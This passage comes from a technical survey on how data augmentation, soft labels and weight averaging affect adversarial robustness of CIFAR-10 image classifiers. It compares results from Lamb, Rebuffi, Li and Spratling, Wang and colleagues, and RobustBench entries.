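$$\lambda(x_i + \delta_i) + (1-\lambda)(x_j + \delta_j) = \big(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j\big) + \big(\lambda\delta_i + (1-\lambda)\delta_j\big).$$

The last bracket is a change to the mixed image that stays within the permitted radius but is not optimised for that image. If both attacks change every pixel value by 8/255 and their signs are unrelated, they cancel at about half of the values when $\lambda = 0.5$. The network therefore trains against a weaker attack than in ordinary adversarial training. Reducing the PGD radius during training would also weaken the attack, and might give a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Comparing the two would show how much mixing itself contributes.

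Lamb and colleagues found no sign of severe gradient masking. Adversarial examples made against other networks did less damage than white-box attacks, and PGD fooled the network on every image at a large enough radius. They did not rely on AutoAttack, which appeared after the first version of their paper.

Their theory extends the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues. For two classes, the mixup loss on adversarial examples is approximately at least as large as the loss when an attacker may move each adversarial example a little further. The conditions are similar, except that the network must classify every adversarial training example correctly, not only every clean one. This is demanding on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network of Wang, Webb and Rainforth correctly classified the adversarial versions of only 67.3% of the training images.

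In a smaller experiment connecting the method to overfitting, Lamb and colleagues froze several trained networks and tested how well a small new network could learn random binary labels for 10,000 examples from their internal representations. The new network reached 92.1% accuracy using representations from a standard network and 97.0% using those from an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training had made individual examples easier to tell apart. Accuracy was 64.2% with manifold mixup and 71.0% with manifold mixup and adversarial training together.

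Mixing therefore greatly reduced the information about individual examples but left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Early stopping seems to matter more for robustness. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped Wide ResNet reached 57.7% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, more than 12 points above every network in Lamb and colleagues' first table. Part of that gap comes from other differences in training, since Lamb and colleagues gave half the weight to clean images.

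### Augmentation with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues found a way to turn less overfitting into more robustness. They combined augmentation with weight averaging, which keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the network's weights $\theta$ during training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta.$$

At $\tau = 0.999$, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates. It does not affect training, and the engineer uses it only for the final network.

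They hypothesized that averaging helps most when the recent versions of the network are about equally robust. With ordinary crops, robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops, so the average includes progressively worse networks. Mixup and CutMix prevent this fall, so they supply many good versions to average even if they don't improve the best single one.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested data augmentation in adversarial training, using TRADES on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They stopped training early and measured robust accuracy with a combination of strong attacks, including two from AutoAttack. For a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, crops alone gave 53.7% without weight averaging and 54.4% with it, while CutMix with weight averaging gave 57.5%. Cutout and two other methods that cut or paste patches also helped clearly, but mixup gained only 0.9 points over crops with averaging.

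CutMix also helped with other architectures. All networks in this table use weight averaging, and the numbers after "Wide ResNet" give the depth and the width multiplier.

| Network | Crops, clean | Crops, robust | CutMix, clean | CutMix, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 50.52% | 80.57% | 52.28% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 86.09% | 57.50% |
| Wide ResNet 34-20 | 85.80% | 55.69% | 87.80% | 59.25% |
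| Wide ResNet 70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 87.25% | 60.07% |

The largest network's 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack was a record for training without extra data, up from 57.20%. With CutMix, the 28-layer network, which has 36 million parameters, also slightly outperformed a 267-million-parameter network trained with crops. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a percentage point, perhaps because the images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can bring in the wrong one.

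To see why weight averaging helped, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of one network from the same training run. Their robust accuracies were nearly identical, at 53.2%, 53.1% and 52.9%. But on the 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Combining networks with different errors usually improves accuracy, and averaging their weights has a similar effect to averaging their predictions if the network is close to linear in the relevant region. With crops, the best $\tau$ was 0.9925, which averages over only about the last hundred updates, because older and newer versions differed too much in quality. With CutMix, longer averages were always better.

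Rebuffi and colleagues give two reasons for mixup's weaker result. One is that a good $\alpha$ is hard to choose. A small $\alpha$ produces images so close to the originals that the network still overfits, while a large one produces images so unnatural that the network underfits. Adversarial training already makes the data hard to fit, so underfitting is a greater risk than in standard training. Mixup worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$. Once both used weight averaging, mixup at $\alpha = 1.4$ did worse than crops alone. Rice and colleagues had chosen that value for the best result at the end of training.

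But CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in 32-pixel-wide images, so distance from the original image can't be the whole explanation. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs augmentations that preserve low-level features such as edges and textures, which blending changes everywhere but a pasted patch leaves intact on both sides of its border. As further evidence, they report that inverting an image's colours or reducing their number harmed robustness. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it directly, since those changes affect more than fine detail.

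### Hardness and diversity

In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) dispute the view that augmentation must be combined with weight averaging to help. They begin by noting that in earlier studies, including that of Rice and colleagues, mixup, Cutout and CutMix had failed to improve meaningfully on flips and crops with early stopping.

One exception was AutoAugment, a set of colour and shape changes chosen by an automatic search. Tack and colleagues had reported that it eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling repeated the experiment and found the same improvement under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the final network reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for a network trained with flips and crops and stopped early. On a smaller network, AutoAugment did better than the baseline under PGD but worse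 under AutoAttack. The large gain therefore appeared only because the attack was weak, much like the gains from FGSM tests of mixup.

Li and Spratling then looked for the properties that make an augmentation useful. They define its hardness with a reference network that has had adversarial training but no augmentation:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}.$$

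The reference network had a robust accuracy of 46.9%. Rotating the images by 15 degrees lowered it to about 30%, so this rotation has a hardness of 1.56. Moderately hard augmentations generally reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond a certain hardness, both robust and clean accuracy fell, even though overfitting continued to shrink.

The best augmentation hardness depended on network size. Cutout worked best with squares of 8 by 8 pixels on a narrow Wide ResNet and 20 by 20 on a ResNet-18. This may explain some of the contradictory results for augmentation, since a setting that suits one network can be too hard for another.

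Diversity helped more consistently. Li and Spratling compared a version of Cutout that removed the same square throughout training with one that moved the square at random. The moving square improved both clean and robust accuracy at nearly every hardness. Choosing at random from a larger set of image transformations, all about equally hard, also improved both.

They used these results to design an augmentation called IDBH, for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It flips the image, crops it and moves the cropped part to a random place on a black background, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random rectangle, all without changing the label. Each operation has its own probability, and a search sets the strengths.

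The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the best version with weight averaging.

| Augmentation | Best during training | End of training | Best with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% |
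| IDBH, stronger version | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% |

Li and Spratling emphasise that IDBH, unlike Cutout and CutMix, beat early-stopped flips and crops even when IDBH was trained to the end. With early stopping allowed for every method, Cutout and CutMix also beat flips and crops on this network, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. On the narrow Wide ResNet they gained almost nothing, while IDBH gained one point. Li and Spratling did not test mixup, and relied on earlier results showing a gain of less than 0.4 points from it.

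These results agree with those of Rebuffi and colleagues more closely than the two papers' titles suggest. Both groups found that CutMix reduces or prevents the decline in robust accuracy. With weight averaging, it added 1.4 points to a ResNet-18 in Li and Spratling's test and 1.8 in Rebuffi and colleagues' test. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that, without averaging, the best CutMix and Cutout networks were only about as robust as the best network trained with crops. The larger gains came from larger networks, which have enough capacity for harder images.

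The disagreement is mainly about whether weight averaging is necessary. IDBH shows that it isn't, although averaging improved IDBH too. On a Wide ResNet 34-10, IDBH raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 55.8%, and a weaker version with weight averaging reached 57.7%. Rebuffi and colleagues got 58.1% with CutMix and weight averaging on an architecture of the same size. The two groups used different training losses and schedules, so the small difference means little. But IDBH never combines two images and did about as well as CutMix, so mixing is probably not essential to the gain.

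### Soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, propose another explanation, that mixup's effect on robustness comes mainly from the softened labels. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with various augmentations, with and without soft labels, and attacked them with FGSM. None of these networks had adversarial training.

| Augmentation | FGSM accuracy, hard labels | FGSM accuracy, soft labels |
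|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 3.91% | 21.14% |
| CutMix | 14.52% | 21.14% |
| Random erasing | 5.59% | 41.56% |
| AugMix | 3.75% | 44.15% |

With hard labels, mixup was no better than training without augmentation, so soft labels appear to account for its gain here. Soft labels helped random erasing and AugMix (which blends several altered copies of one image) much more than they helped mixup. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from combining diverse augmentations with soft labels.

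However, FGSM is a poor test of this claim because soft labels can mislead gradient attacks, as Fu and colleagues showed for label smoothing. In the paper's main comparison, mixup's accuracy was 21.4% under FGSM but only 6.2% under PGD. On SVHN, its PGD accuracy was 1.4%, compared with 9.8% for a network without augmentation. Mixup may therefore look robust under FGSM only because its soft labels mislead the attack.

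Some of the numbers may also be unreliable. Mixup and CutMix have the same clean and FGSM accuracy in the soft-label results but differ in the main comparison, which suggests a copying error. The PGD attack was probably weak or misconfigured, because the adversarially trained network scored 68.0% under PGD and only 49.0% under FGSM. Ten well-chosen PGD steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one FGSM step at the same radius. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the high PGD score to training with the same attack. AutoAttack results could settle the question, but the paper does not report any.

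Soft labels can't be the main reason augmentation helps adversarial training. Cutout and IDBH keep the original label and still improve robustness under AutoAttack, while mixup softens the label and gains less than Cutout. Softening labels may still reduce robust overfitting in other ways. Li and Spratling cite a method based on knowledge distillation, in which one network's predictions serve as soft labels for another. A ResNet-18 trained with this method ended with 49.7% robust accuracy, compared with 42.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

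### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares classifiers under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, a Wide ResNet 94-16 with MeanSparse, from Amini and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its robust accuracy is well above the 70.69% of the 2023 entry that *Auto-ART* (2026) describes as the state of the art.

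The leading network is about 15 points more robust than the record Rebuffi and colleagues set without extra data. Mixing is unlikely to account for much of this difference, since CutMix added about three points in their experiments. Scale probably contributes, because the network is deeper than theirs and has the same width multiplier. But the entries differ in size, data and training method, so their ranks don't show how much each matters.

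In closer comparisons, between networks with the same architecture, those trained with generated images have higher robust accuracy than those trained with better augmentation, although they also differ in other details of training. An older copy of the leaderboard, in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 58.5%, six points above Li and Spratling's best ResNet-18, which combined IDBH with weight averaging and a further regulariser. For the Wide ResNet 34-10, an entry trained with 10 million synthetic images has 60.3%, compared with 58.2% for Li and Spratling's best combination.

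Generated images still fit the vicinal scheme, since they are virtual examples drawn from an estimate of $P$. But that estimate comes from a model trained to produce realistic images rather than from interpolating linearly between training images.

Progress on the leaderboard has also reduced the loss of clean accuracy that Lamb and colleagues set out to lower. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel could match with a standard network of identical architecture, the robust network was on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean images. Lamb and colleagues measured the same 7.9-point loss for ordinary adversarial training in 2019, and mixup reduced it to two points. The MeanSparse network has almost the same clean accuracy as their mixup version, but it correctly classifies 75.3% of images under AutoAttack, while theirs classified 45.1% correctly under 20 steps of PGD. The MeanSparse network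 is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison.
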